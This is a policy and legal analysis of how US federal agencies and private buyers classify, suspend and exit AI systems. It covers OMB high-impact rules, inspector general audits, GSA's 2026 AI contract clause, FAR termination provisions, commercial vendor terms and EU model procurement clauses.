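In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not, which puts those uses outside the rule. Together with the 445 high-impact uses, that makes 555 candidates for the safeguards, of which agencies exempted about a fifth.

Brookings compared the two years by matching more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of the uses classified as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, agencies kept 175 in the regulated category and downgraded 32. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and some of the downgraded tools helped FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency gave as its reason that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies moved eight other uses into the regulated category. The matching leaves out any use that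 an agency renamed, so the true numbers of downgrades and upgrades are probably higher.

HHS went furthest, keeping none of its four regulated uses from 2024 in the category. One had helped the office that cares for unaccompanied migrant children work through a backlog of reports about the safety of children it had released. The 2024 entry listed recommending which reports to read first among the tool's functions. A very similar entry in the 2025 inventory lists only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and HHS judged the use not high-impact on that ground. If HHS removed the ranking, the new label is reasonable, because a tool that extracts data is less likely to delay the response to an urgent report. But HHS has changed only the description if staff still use the output to decide what to read first.

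Some downgrades look sensible. The two tools that Energy relabelled were Microsoft's Copilot for office software and a tool for building similar assistants, and most uses of them are not high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the 2024 rules, told FedScoop that "principal basis" is hard to judge when a person and a system reach a decision together. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test is easier to apply, but it would cover many more systems, including plenty of harmless ones.

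### OPM's memo on hiring as a test case

OPM's August 2026 memo advised that AI for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact, but its conditions are stricter than that conclusion suggests. OPM called the test "functional, not formal," meaning that it depends on what actually justified the decision, and an official's signature is not enough. For résumé screening, the official must review the underlying documents as well as the AI's summary, and must justify the result from those documents. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without doing so, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact and apply the minimum practices. OPM asked for particular care with recommendations to reject someone. The exemption does not apply if the official's recorded reasons merely restate the AI's.

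Suppose 300 people apply for a post. An official who spends ten minutes reading each application needs 50 hours, while one who spends a minute reading an AI summary of each needs five. Under OPM's interpretation, the agency can leave its tool outside the rule only if the official reads the full applications. Yet reading just the summaries would do far more to bring the average time to hire down to the government's target of 80 days.

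OPM consulted OMB on its view but noted that it was not an official OMB determination. Each agency still has to assess its own workflow and document the result for its chief AI officer. An exemption leaves other duties in place, including checking that the tool applies veterans' preference correctly and giving rejected applicants a way to seek reconsideration.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a critic of the memo, linked OPM's reasoning to agencies' inventories in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). In those inventories, agencies had often concluded that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't directly make the decision.

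A more practical problem is that agencies may lack the staff to do the independent review. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quoted Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), as saying "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas was talking about AI agents in general and wanted tight limits on what they could do, so his remark isn't evidence about hiring offices specifically. But staff cuts make it less likely that anyone will spend those 50 hours.

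### What auditors found

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have checked the inventories at two agencies and found that neither had properly sorted its AI uses.

At USDA, the inspector general picked eight AI uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked for the department's assessments. The office of the chief information officer had not performed or documented the reviews as required, according to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The department had also missed the April deadline for the minimum practices. Of its 82 operating AI uses, 73 had started without an authorization to operate. A missing authorization is a security problem, and it also leaves a department with no approval to suspend if it wants to halt the system.

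The inspector general blamed a process that put adopting AI ahead of controlling it. USDA accepted all four recommendations and promised new rules and checks, with deadlines between June and December 2026. None of the recommendations was to switch off the unassessed systems in the meantime, even though M-25-21 requires agencies to discontinue high-impact uses that don't comply.

The SBA reported no high-impact uses for 2025. Its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, and disputed its treatment of a fraud-detection pilot, which was built with the data company Palantir under a $300,000 deal and left out of the inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that managers told the auditors the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The auditors seem to be right, because fraud detection is on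 OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes. The managers could reply that investigators make the final decision, or that pilots can qualify for an exemption, but an exempt pilot still needs certification and central tracking. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses. By July it was expanding its anti-fraud work with Palantir.

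GAO has mostly found incomplete records. GAO (2026) found gaps in the tax agency's inventory and too few skilled staff to support its AI tools after job cuts. GAO also still lists as open an earlier recommendation that DHS verify the accuracy of its inventory. Langevin cited a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies, so weak compliance predates both memoranda. Agencies also need skilled digital staff to test or replace a system, but FAS noted that 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and that cuts fell on whole digital teams, including DHS's AI Corps.

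### Did agencies fix their systems or avoid the rule?

Agencies may have stopped few systems because they brought them up to standard. The best evidence for this is that the VA filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. The Brookings matching also supports it, because agencies kept 85 percent of the previously regulated uses in the high-impact category when they could have dropped them. DHS eventually filled in most of its missing information and moved one airport-screening tool up to high-impact.

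This evidence is weaker than it looks because agencies complete these fields themselves, and a completed field doesn't show how accurate the system was or what changed. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information, though agencies including the VA and DHS have since added some of it. Friedler noticed that the VA's original 2025 entries had less detail on protecting veterans than its 2024 ones.

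Agencies may instead have avoided the rule by moving uses out of the category. Energy and the EPA both relabelled systems in the month of the deadline, which fits this explanation, as does the licence-plate reader's return to pilot status. One DHS case fits less well. Customs and Border Protection filled in the risk-management sections for a mobile identity tool for travellers, then downgraded the tool and erased those sections. Downgrading a system after most of the paperwork is done saves an agency less work, though it still frees the agency from the continuing duties.

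Neither explanation covers agencies that kept using their systems. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that none of the FBI's nine deployed high-impact uses had met the requirements in January, and that the Justice Department had posted no update by August. By then the FBI had 139 approved uses, compared with 50 on its public list. The FBI may have met the requirements after January without reporting it publicly. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that the department had described work on the requirements as under way and had withheld some information from the inventory.

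Nearly half of all high-impact uses are at the VA, which reported that it complied. Justice has about 113 and DHS more than 50, together over a third of the total, and neither department had shown compliance by the deadline. Some of their uses were not yet deployed, so the duty to stop did not apply to them. M-25-21 required the departments to bring the deployed uses into compliance or discontinue them, but there is no public sign that OMB made either department switch anything off.

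## Government contract terms for suspending and ending AI use

A department that switches off a high-impact system because it never finished the required testing still has a contract with the vendor, which is not at fault. OMB's rule doesn't release the department from paying. The amount it owes depends mostly on contract clauses much older than AI and, since October 2026, on a clause GSA wrote for large language models.

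### Ending or pausing a federal contract

The cheapest way for an agency to stop using an AI system is often to let the contract expire. Federal service contracts usually cover a base year followed by option years, and an agency that doesn't exercise an option owes nothing for the remaining years. An agency that wants to leave sooner relies on the standard clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing.

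Termination for convenience is the broadest power. Courts interfere only if the agency acted in bad faith or clearly abused its discretion, which vendors rarely prove. Under the standard clause for commercial purchases, the vendor must stop work and make its suppliers stop too. The agency then pays the share of the price that matches the share of the work done, plus reasonable charges that resulted from the termination. It doesn't pay the profit the vendor expected on the rest. If an agency ends a one-year, $1.2 million subscription after five months, it owes $500,000 for the work done, plus the charges. Those might cover computing capacity that the vendor reserved for the agency and can't cancel.

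After a termination for cause, the agency owes nothing for services it hasn't accepted, and it can claim damages, including the extra cost of buying a replacement. Unless the breach is a late delivery, the agency normally has to send a cure notice before terminating, which tells the vendor what is wrong and gives it time to fix the problem, traditionally at least ten days. If the vendor contests the termination, the agency has to prove the breach. If it can't, the termination is treated as one for convenience, and the agency owes roughly what it would have owed for that, plus its legal costs. Vendors have good reason to contest a termination for cause, because it goes on a record that agencies consult when they award later contracts.

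A stop-work order is the traditional way to pause work under a contract. A contracting officer, who signs and manages contracts for an agency, can order the vendor in writing to stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. Before the order expires, the officer must either cancel it or terminate the work. If the pause raised the vendor's costs, the vendor can ask for a higher price or more time. Stop-work orders suit a vendor that is building something, since its staff can stop working. They suit a hosted model less well, because the vendor keeps running it for other customers even when the agency isn't using it. The stop-work clause is optional, and contracts for commercial software often leave it out.

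Many agencies buy AI by placing orders under a master contract that GSA negotiated. An agency can terminate its own order, but only GSA can terminate the master contract. If one agency terminates its order, the vendor can still take orders from every other agency.

### AI from a reseller or inside a larger product

When an agency buys through a reseller, it exercises all of these powers against the reseller. Suppose the developer updates its model, the new version starts producing fake case numbers, and the agency terminates for cause. The agency has to show that the reseller broke the contract, even though the reseller didn't change the model and can't repair it. If the reseller promised access to a named model but made no promise about accuracy, it may not have broken the contract.

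Termination for convenience avoids that argument but may cost the agency more when buying through a reseller than when buying directly from the developer. If a reseller prepaid the developer $1 million for a year of non-refundable licences and the agency leaves after five months, about $580,000 of those licences are unused. The reseller will probably ask the agency to cover that amount as a charge that resulted from the termination. The standard clause excludes costs that the vendor could reasonably have avoided, so the two sides would argue about whether the reseller should have bought monthly licences.

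If the model is part of a larger product, the agency can terminate just that part of the contract, because the standard clause covers the contract "or any part" of it. This works well if the AI feature has its own price. If the agency pays one price for case-management software with a built-in assistant, it's unclear how much to take off the bill. The agency can still turn the assistant off if the software allows it, but it will probably keep paying for it until it renegotiates. An agency can easily ask for a separate price before the contract starts, and having one makes it much easier to drop the AI feature later.

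### What OMB told agencies to put in their contracts

The government's general powers to suspend or end a contract determine who pays whom, but they don't ensure that the agency gets its data in a usable form or that its staff know how the system was set up. OMB tried to fill that gap with its two memoranda on buying AI.

Young's M-24-18 hardly had time to matter. It applied to solicitations from 23 March 2025, and Vought replaced it with M-25-22 eleven days later.

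M-25-22 calls for knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and clear terms on licences and prices. Knowledge transfer means the vendor passes on what it has learned about running the system, such as the instructions it wrote for the model, the settings it chose and the errors it found. Without this, an agency that leaves the vendor keeps its documents but has to work out again how to get useful answers about them. When a contract ends, the agency is also supposed to secure continuing rights to the data and to anything the vendor derived from it.

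These instructions cover what agencies should negotiate, but an agency with little experience may negotiate badly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, M-25-22's exemption for commercial products depends on whether the vendor customised the product for government use and whether the product has substantial functions besides AI.

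The rule that a vendor should pay for its own removal came from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which M-26-04 implements. The order permits agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It directed agencies to write those principles into their contracts and to charge decommissioning costs to a vendor if they terminated the contract because the vendor broke its terms and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time.

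The order addresses political slant, but a clause that makes a vendor pay to remove its own system could be useful for many other problems. Removal costs often make it expensive to leave a vendor, and an agency that expects the vendor to bear them has less reason to put up with a bad system. The clause's usefulness depends largely on which failures count, how much the vendor has to pay, and how hard it is to prove the failure. GSA changed all three in 2026.

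### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, five days before OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing procedures. It planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, the set of master contracts through which agencies buy commercial products and services. Vendors had two weeks to comment. After they protested, GSA delayed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reported. GovWin thought the draft heavily favoured the government.

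GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered all "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", whether or not they involved a language model. The government could suspend use of a system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". If an agency terminated a contract for cause because the vendor failed to follow the unbiased AI principles, the vendor owed "reasonable decommissioning costs", which GSA didn't define or limit.

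GSA published a revised draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. It issued the final text in late September.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | AI capabilities of any kind | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or where the model is incidental | Products with a language model as a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
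| **Suspension** | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Same as March | At any time |
| **Duty to be truthful** | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Develop and monitor the model in line with the principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective |
| **Vendor's share of decommissioning costs after termination for cause** | All reasonable costs | Reasonable costs up to a cap, if the vendor doesn't fix the problem after written notice | Up to 25% of the affected order |

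The March draft also had the most concrete terms on leaving a vendor. It required vendors to let agencies export their data, including conversation histories and custom knowledge bases, in open formats such as JSON or XML that other software can read. The export had to preserve the links between records and be complete enough for another system to rebuild them. This standard is sensible because a benefits office could do little with 200,000 exported conversations if it had no record of which claim each one concerned.

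The draft gave the government ownership of custom work, including any changes to a model from extra training on government data, while the vendor kept the underlying model. This ownership is of limited use to an agency that leaves a closed model, because the custom part generally won't run without the underlying model. The agency would have to take its training examples and instructions to another vendor and redo the customization. With an open-weight model, it could keep both the underlying model and the changes.

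When a contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete the government's data and custom work unless the government directs otherwise in writing. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, quoted the final clause's list of what must be deleted, which includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" as well as copies and backups. (An embedding is a numerical representation of a text that lets software search by meaning.) The deletion protects the agency's secrets, but if the agency terminates the contract before exporting what a replacement system needs, the vendor may delete that material first, as the contract requires.

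### What "at any time" adds

Both drafts tied suspension to performance issues, which would have made it harder for an agency to act on a suspicion without proof. Suppose an outside researcher reports that a model sometimes inserts security flaws into the code it writes, but the agency's own copy has passed every test. Under either draft, the vendor could have argued that there was no performance issue, or that it had already addressed the matter by publishing a reply. The final clause lets the agency suspend use before investigating, and the agency doesn't have to accept the vendor's view of when the problem is over.

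The new wording also no longer ties suspension to repair. An agency could suspend a model because an OMB deadline has passed, because its own staff haven't finished an impact assessment, or because of a political dispute with the vendor. Unlike a stop-work order, a suspension under the clause has no 90-day limit, at least in the wording that Will quoted.

The right to suspend is less valuable if the agency keeps paying. The March draft had no term on payment during a suspension, and the published summaries of the final clause mention none, so whether the agency keeps paying probably depends on how the order is priced. An agency that pays for each request stops paying when it stops sending requests. An agency with a $1.2 million annual subscription that suspends the model for two months spends $200,000 on a service it isn't using, unless it negotiated a credit. It could terminate for convenience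 instead, but then it would have to buy the model again if the suspicion proved unfounded.

This change favoured the government, unlike most of those GSA made after June, which favoured vendors. Vendors may not have minded much, because a customer on a fixed subscription could already stop using the service.

### Which contracts the clause reaches

GSA put its clause into effect through a class deviation, which covers a whole category of contracts at once. The government had already used class deviations to rewrite the FAR. For example, the Department of Commerce (2025) told its contracting officers to use revised language for FAR parts 1 through 53 before the formal rulemaking.

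GSA (2026), the memorandum behind GSA's deviations, allows contracting officers to use the new language immediately and requires them to use it in solicitations issued on or after the effective date, which for the AI clause was 19 October 2026. They can also add it to an existing contract, but "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the vendor has to get something in return. An agency that signed a three-year order in 2025 and now wants the right to suspend at any time may have to pay for it. The deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of the permanent regulation, so a future administrator could withdraw it with another memorandum.

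The deviation applies to GSA's own contracts, but its reach is wide because other agencies place orders under them. Alston & Bird, writing about the June draft, listed the Federal Supply Schedule (another name for the Multiple Award Schedule), the government-wide technology contracts and OASIS+, a contract for professional services. GSA scheduled the clause for the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, in an update called Refresh 34. If an agency buys a model under its own contract, the clause applies only if the agency copies it. Otherwise, the agency relies on the general powers and whatever terms it negotiated.

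In GSA contracts, the clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an autonomous agent or a similar product, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes the clause as "self-deleting", meaning that it doesn't apply, when only the contractor's internal systems use a language model. For example, a consulting firm that drafts its reports with a chatbot doesn't normally have to comply.

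The clause covers few of the systems that prompted the duty to stop. A model that scores claims for fraud, or rates how likely a person is to abscond, usually isn't a language model. The March draft would have covered such systems, but under the final clause an agency that finds one failing has no special right to suspend it or to claim the cost of removing it. A writing assistant in an office suite now falls under the clause, although M-25-22 may exempt the same product as a common commercial product. This is probably because the clause is meant to protect data, as GSA's title for the June draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Data*, suggests. A writing assistant handles a great deal of government data even if nobody's benefits depend on it.

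### Who pays to remove the system

Suppose an agency has an $8 million order for a language model built into its correspondence system. The agency terminates the order for cause, and it costs $3 million to disconnect the model, export the data and rebuild the parts that depended on it. The vendor's liability is capped at 25% of the order's value, so the vendor pays at most $2 million and the agency pays at least $1 million. If the work had cost $1.5 million, the vendor could have owed all of it, because that amount is below the cap.

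If the agency terminates the same order for convenience, it pays the full $3 million itself and also owes the vendor for the termination. Proving cause is worth up to $2 million to the agency, minus its legal costs. An agency that expects a long dispute may reasonably give up that money to leave quickly.

The cap depends on what the agency paid for the model, while the cost of removing the model depends on how deeply the agency built it into its work. A $100,000 pilot order has a cap of $25,000, even if staff connected the pilot to a dozen other systems. Vendors that charge the least to gain a foothold would therefore have the least to pay for their removal. Under deals that GSA announced in August 2025, before the clause existed, agencies could get a year of ChatGPT or Claude for $1. If the clause had applied to those orders, the cap would have been 25 cents.

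The cap also seems inconsistent with Executive Order 14319, which told agencies to charge decommissioning costs to the vendor without mentioning a limit. GSA could reply that unlimited liability would have driven vendors away or made them raise their prices. An agency that must pay part of the bill also has a reason to keep it down, and is less tempted to rebuild its whole correspondence system at the vendor's expense.

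It isn't clear what counts as a decommissioning cost. The term surely covers cutting off access and exporting data, and it might cover running two systems side by side for three months. The price of a replacement looks more like the damages an agency can already claim after any termination for cause, but a vendor would want the cap to cover those damages too. In the example, if a replacement costs $1 million more than the old model would have, the agency would try to claim that $1 million on top of the $2 million.

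Proving cause is harder than it appears from the cost rule, because the vendor now owes only reasonable efforts to make the model accurate. If it made those efforts, it is not in breach even if the model gives wrong answers every day. An agency would have to show what the vendor failed to do in training or configuring the model, and the vendor holds most of that evidence. An agency that wants to recover its costs would do better to write measurable requirements into its own order, such as a maximum error rate on an agreed set of cases. Missing that target would be a breach regardless of the vendor's efforts, though the clause's special rule on decommissioning might not cover such a breach.

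### What vendors and lawyers objected to

The March draft made the contractor liable for removal costs without first giving it a chance to fix the problem, and it didn't require GSA to explain how it had decided that a model broke the principles. The executive order had already provided for a reasonable period to fix problems, so vendors had a strong case for objecting. In the June draft, GSA added written notice, time to fix the failure, a cap on the contractor's liability, and a duty to share enough information for the contractor to understand the finding. Crowell & Moring called this a likely "meaningful improvement" for contractors. These steps delay an agency only if it wants the vendor to pay the removal costs. An agency worried about harm can suspend the model on the day it sends the notice.

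Contractors' main complaint was that GSA held them responsible for models they didn't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that because the clause overrode commercial terms, a contractor would owe the government things it had no power to obtain under its own agreement with a model developer. The Coalition asked GSA to excuse contractors when the developer refused to cooperate. BSA, which represents software companies, complained that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to developers. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's model does, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

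This complaint is fair about who is to blame, but less persuasive as a reason to leave an agency without a remedy. The agency can't sue a developer it has no contract with, and the contractor chose the model and earns money from supplying it. If neither is responsible for the model, the agency bears the loss from every failure. Under GSA's compromise, the prime contractor, which is the company that signs with the government, remains responsible for carrying out the clause but owes only "best efforts" in vetting its AI subcontractors. It must pass the clause's requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

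The June draft also posed a problem for open models, because it required a contractor to pass requirements down to the model's developer, and a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may never know that the government uses it. PSC (2026), the comments of the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called these duties unworkable for open-weight developers, and Nvidia said that the draft would exclude them from government contracts. Access to open-weight models also matters for leaving a vendor, because an agency that runs its own copy of one can move it to another host. GSA's switch to covering subcontractors that handle government data seems to answer most of the objection. But GSA exempted only fully open models and open-source components, not open-weight models, from the pass-down of its rules on foreign control.

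People who otherwise disagree criticized the unbiased AI principles. Vendors thought the principles were too vague to promise to follow, and civil liberties groups feared that officials would use them to punish companies for views expressed in their models' output. GSA cut the list of principles. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reacted with "Hallelujah". She thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and in a contract.

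The final version still requires contractors to supply documents about the principles on request, and still lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought this version left less room for political misuse, but that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". The right to suspend at any time adds to that leverage, because an official who dislikes a model's answers no longer needs to claim that it performs badly. However, the government could always have terminated the contract for convenience.

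Vendors wanted a narrower clause than they got. In August, the Coalition asked GSA to exempt commercial products with AI features, including large office and business software packages. GSA excluded contractors' internal tools but expressly included document and productivity tools. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, said in October that several parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

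Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA has no independent authority to make a rule for the whole government. GSA can answer that the deviation covers only its own contracts. But an agency that wants a language model quickly will often have to use one of those contracts, so the clause may work much like a government-wide rule without having gone through the procedure for one. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but has set no date for it. Some companies warned over the summer that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts instead. An agency that bought from them that way would have to negotiate its own right to suspend use.

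## Private companies' contracts and the European rules on exit

A private company has to negotiate its own right to suspend or leave, because nobody writes standard clauses for it as GSA does for federal agencies. If it accepts a vendor's published terms, it can nearly always stop using the system but often has to keep paying for it. Law Insider's *Ceasing Services Use* quotes a line from Google's master agreements: "Customer may stop using the Services at any time." But an insurer that commits to spend $3 million with a vendor over a year, and stops after $1 million, will usually still owe the other $2 million.

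Under European law, financial firms must have termination rights and a tested exit plan, cloud customers have a right to switch providers, and organisations that use high-risk AI will have to suspend its use if it appears dangerous. None of these rules stops a vendor from charging for the rest of a fixed term.

### What customers owe when they leave

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are the easiest to leave of the four large vendors' terms. The customer can end the agreement at any time by giving notice, and owes fees only for what it has used, unless it negotiated a different deal. Anthropic can also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice, but a company that built its claims handling around Claude could easily need longer to replace it.

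OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 gave neither side a right to terminate for convenience. A customer could leave if OpenAI became insolvent, materially weakened the service or its security, or failed to fix a breach of the agreement within 30 days. Customers could cancel minimum commitments only in narrow cases, and any unpaid part fell due at once when the agreement ended, unless the customer had terminated for cause. OpenAI replaced that version with one dated 1 January 2026. The newer text still makes fees non-refundable by default, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

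A customer that wants to leave after a loss of functionality must decide within five business days of OpenAI's notice, and then give OpenAI 30 days' written notice. The 2025 text left it unclear whether such a customer still owed its minimum commitment. The payment clause excused customers from paying where the agreement "specifically permitted" it, which might cover this case, but the termination clause excused only those that left "for cause". A customer with a large commitment should settle this with OpenAI before signing.

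Google's terms allow termination for convenience, but "subject to any financial commitments", according to Redress Compliance's *Google's standard terms already grant you termination for convenience* (2026). A customer who ends the agreement still owes the money it promised to spend. Redress Compliance, which advises companies on software contracts, thinks Google will almost never delete those words from a deal with committed spending. It suggests negotiating a partial exit instead, which it values at 20 to 30 percent of the remaining commitment. For a customer with $6 million left to spend, that would be $1.2 million to $1.8 million.

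Microsoft's charge for leaving early depends on the product. Under a subscription agreement that Microsoft last updated in March 2019 and still had online in September 2026, a customer that leaves an Azure cloud subscription after the first 30 days pays for the rest of the term. For most other subscriptions, it pays one month's fee and gets the rest back. If a company pays $50,000 a month on a one-year plan and leaves after five months, it owes another $350,000 for Azure, but only $50,000 for most other subscriptions. A customer can avoid both charges by paying monthly for actual usage, normally at a higher price. Many newer customers sign a different Microsoft agreement, so they need to check their own terms.

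| Vendor and date of terms | When the customer can leave early | What it still owes | When the vendor can suspend service |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 (since replaced) | After an unfixed breach, insolvency, or a material cut in functionality or security | Any unpaid minimum commitment, unless it leaves for cause | Legal requirement, breach of terms, security emergency |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | At any time | Fees for usage so far, unless it agreed otherwise | Risk to the service, breach of terms, legal bar, material rise in cost, loss of a supplier |
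| Google Cloud, October 2026 | At any time | Remaining financial commitments | Late payment or risk of non-payment, abuse of generative AI, among others |
| Microsoft, March 2019 | At any time | Azure: the rest of the term after 30 days. Most others: one month's fee | Non-payment, breach of terms, threat to customer data, unanswered infringement claim |

Renewal can extend these debts. Microsoft preselects automatic renewal for committed subscriptions, but the customer can change this at any time during the term. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that wanted to leave or buy less had to say so at least 30 days before the next term started. A company that discovers a problem two weeks before an automatic renewal may therefore have to pay for another year.

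A customer could avoid most of these costs by terminating for cause, but has little to base a claim on. Anthropic provides its service "as is" and doesn't warrant that outputs are accurate. OpenAI warranted in 2025 that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but a model that gives bad legal advice may still match documentation that includes a warning to check its answers.

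Customers also need to retrieve their data before they end the contract. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers lost access immediately on termination, with no separate period for retrieval, and OpenAI deleted their content within 30 days. Anthropic's customers also lose access on termination, and Anthropic promptly destroys their confidential information if they ask.

### When the vendor stops first

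A vendor can interrupt the service much more easily than a customer can stop paying for it. Anthropic may suspend access if a supplier cuts it off, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. According to Google Cloud's change log, Google added a suspension clause on generative AI safety and abuse in October 2024. In September 2026, ConductAtlas detected a further change that lets Google suspend customers on delayed payment plans if it reasonably thinks they may not pay.

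Microsoft's agreement sets tighter limits on suspending a customer. Microsoft suspends only the minimum necessary part of the service and usually gives notice first. But if the customer hasn't fully dealt with the cause within 60 days, Microsoft may terminate the subscription and delete the customer's data without a retention period.

Governments can also force a suspension. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US government directive of 12 June 2026. Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to some recent subscribers. Tech Jacks Solutions warned business customers that standard service agreements typically don't cover such an event. Under Anthropic's published terms, a business customer would have no claim for its losses from the interruption.

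More often, a vendor retires a model because it has a newer one. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act sooner. In June 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from mid-October to 14 January 2027, although both look like generally available models. Customers who trained their own version of a model lose it when OpenAI retires the base model.

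The same model can have different retirement dates depending on who hosts it. Microsoft offers generally available OpenAI models on Azure for at least 12 months and lets existing customers keep an older version for another six months. After that, requests to the model return errors, according to Microsoft Learn.

Customers therefore have to replace models regularly, which gives them some practice at leaving. The practice is limited because a customer usually moves to the same vendor's next model, under the same account and contract. But the customer can keep the tests it ran and the list of systems it had to change, and use both if it later leaves the vendor.

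### Terms a careful buyer negotiates

A buyer's most useful addition is a right to suspend without paying when a defined event occurs. Vendors are unlikely to grant a free right to pause for any reason, since they may have reserved computing capacity. They might accept a list of events that both sides can check:

- the developer warns customers of a serious fault in the model;
- a regulator opens an investigation into it;
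- the error rate on an agreed set of cases passes a limit;
- the vendor doesn't report a security incident within the agreed time.

The contract then has to settle who pays for the suspension. On a subscription of €2.4 million a year, a 45-day suspension is worth about €296,000. The vendor could credit that amount or add 45 days to the end of the term. Extra time costs the vendor less, but is worth nothing to a buyer that decides not to resume the service. The credit is therefore the better choice for a buyer worried about a serious fault.

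A buyer also needs a right to leave when the vendor changes the model. The standard right in OpenAI's agreement covers an update that materially reduces functionality, but a new model might do everything the old one did and still make worse decisions in one customer's work. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against both models before they switch, and a buyer can turn that advice into a contract term. For example, if the old model made 20 mistakes on 1,000 past cases, the contract could let the buyer leave without a penalty if the replacement makes more than 30 on the same cases, and keep using the old model while switching vendors. The vendor will reasonably want to see the cases, but the buyer should hold some back so that nobody can tune the model to pass.

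In transition help, the vendor usually keeps the service running for some months at the old price, exports the data and answers the new supplier's questions. This works well when a buyer leaves over price. A buyer that no longer trusts the system needs the export and the answers without having to keep using it, so it should be able to buy them separately from the continued service.

Companies that get a model through an integrator have the same difficulty as agencies that buy through a reseller. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave third parties no rights, so an integrator's customer couldn't enforce it. The customer should ask the integrator for a setting that turns the model off, a lower price while it is off, and copies of any warning or retirement notice the developer sends the integrator. A choice of models would help even more, because the customer could drop one developer and keep the product.

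The integrator may have its own reason to resist. If it owes a developer a minimum amount, it loses money when its customers turn that developer's model off. ServiceNow, whose software handles many companies' internal requests, signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026. The deal includes a revenue commitment from ServiceNow, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). The exact value depends on how many customers use OpenAI's models inside ServiceNow's products.

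A buyer should put the terms it negotiates in the document that takes precedence over the others. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the order form prevailed over every other document, while terms in the customer's own purchase order had no effect. OpenAI could change its general terms by posting an update, but the update applied to a customer that had already signed an order form only if the law required the change or the customer started using a newer feature. Small customers who order through a web page don't have this protection and have little chance to negotiate.

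### The EU's model clauses for public buyers

European public bodies can base their contracts for buying AI on voluntary model clauses. A group of public procurement specialists published the clauses in 2023, with support from the European Commission, and updated them in March 2025. They build on earlier clauses by the City of Amsterdam. One version follows the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a lighter version covers other systems.

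A city that buys software to select welfare claims for investigation could attach the high-risk version of the clauses to its contract. The supplier would then have to manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record its operation. City staff would have to be able to disregard or reverse an output and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. If the supplier had reason to think the system no longer met the clauses, it would have to correct the fault immediately and tell the city. It would also have to help the city explain individual decisions to the people they affect.

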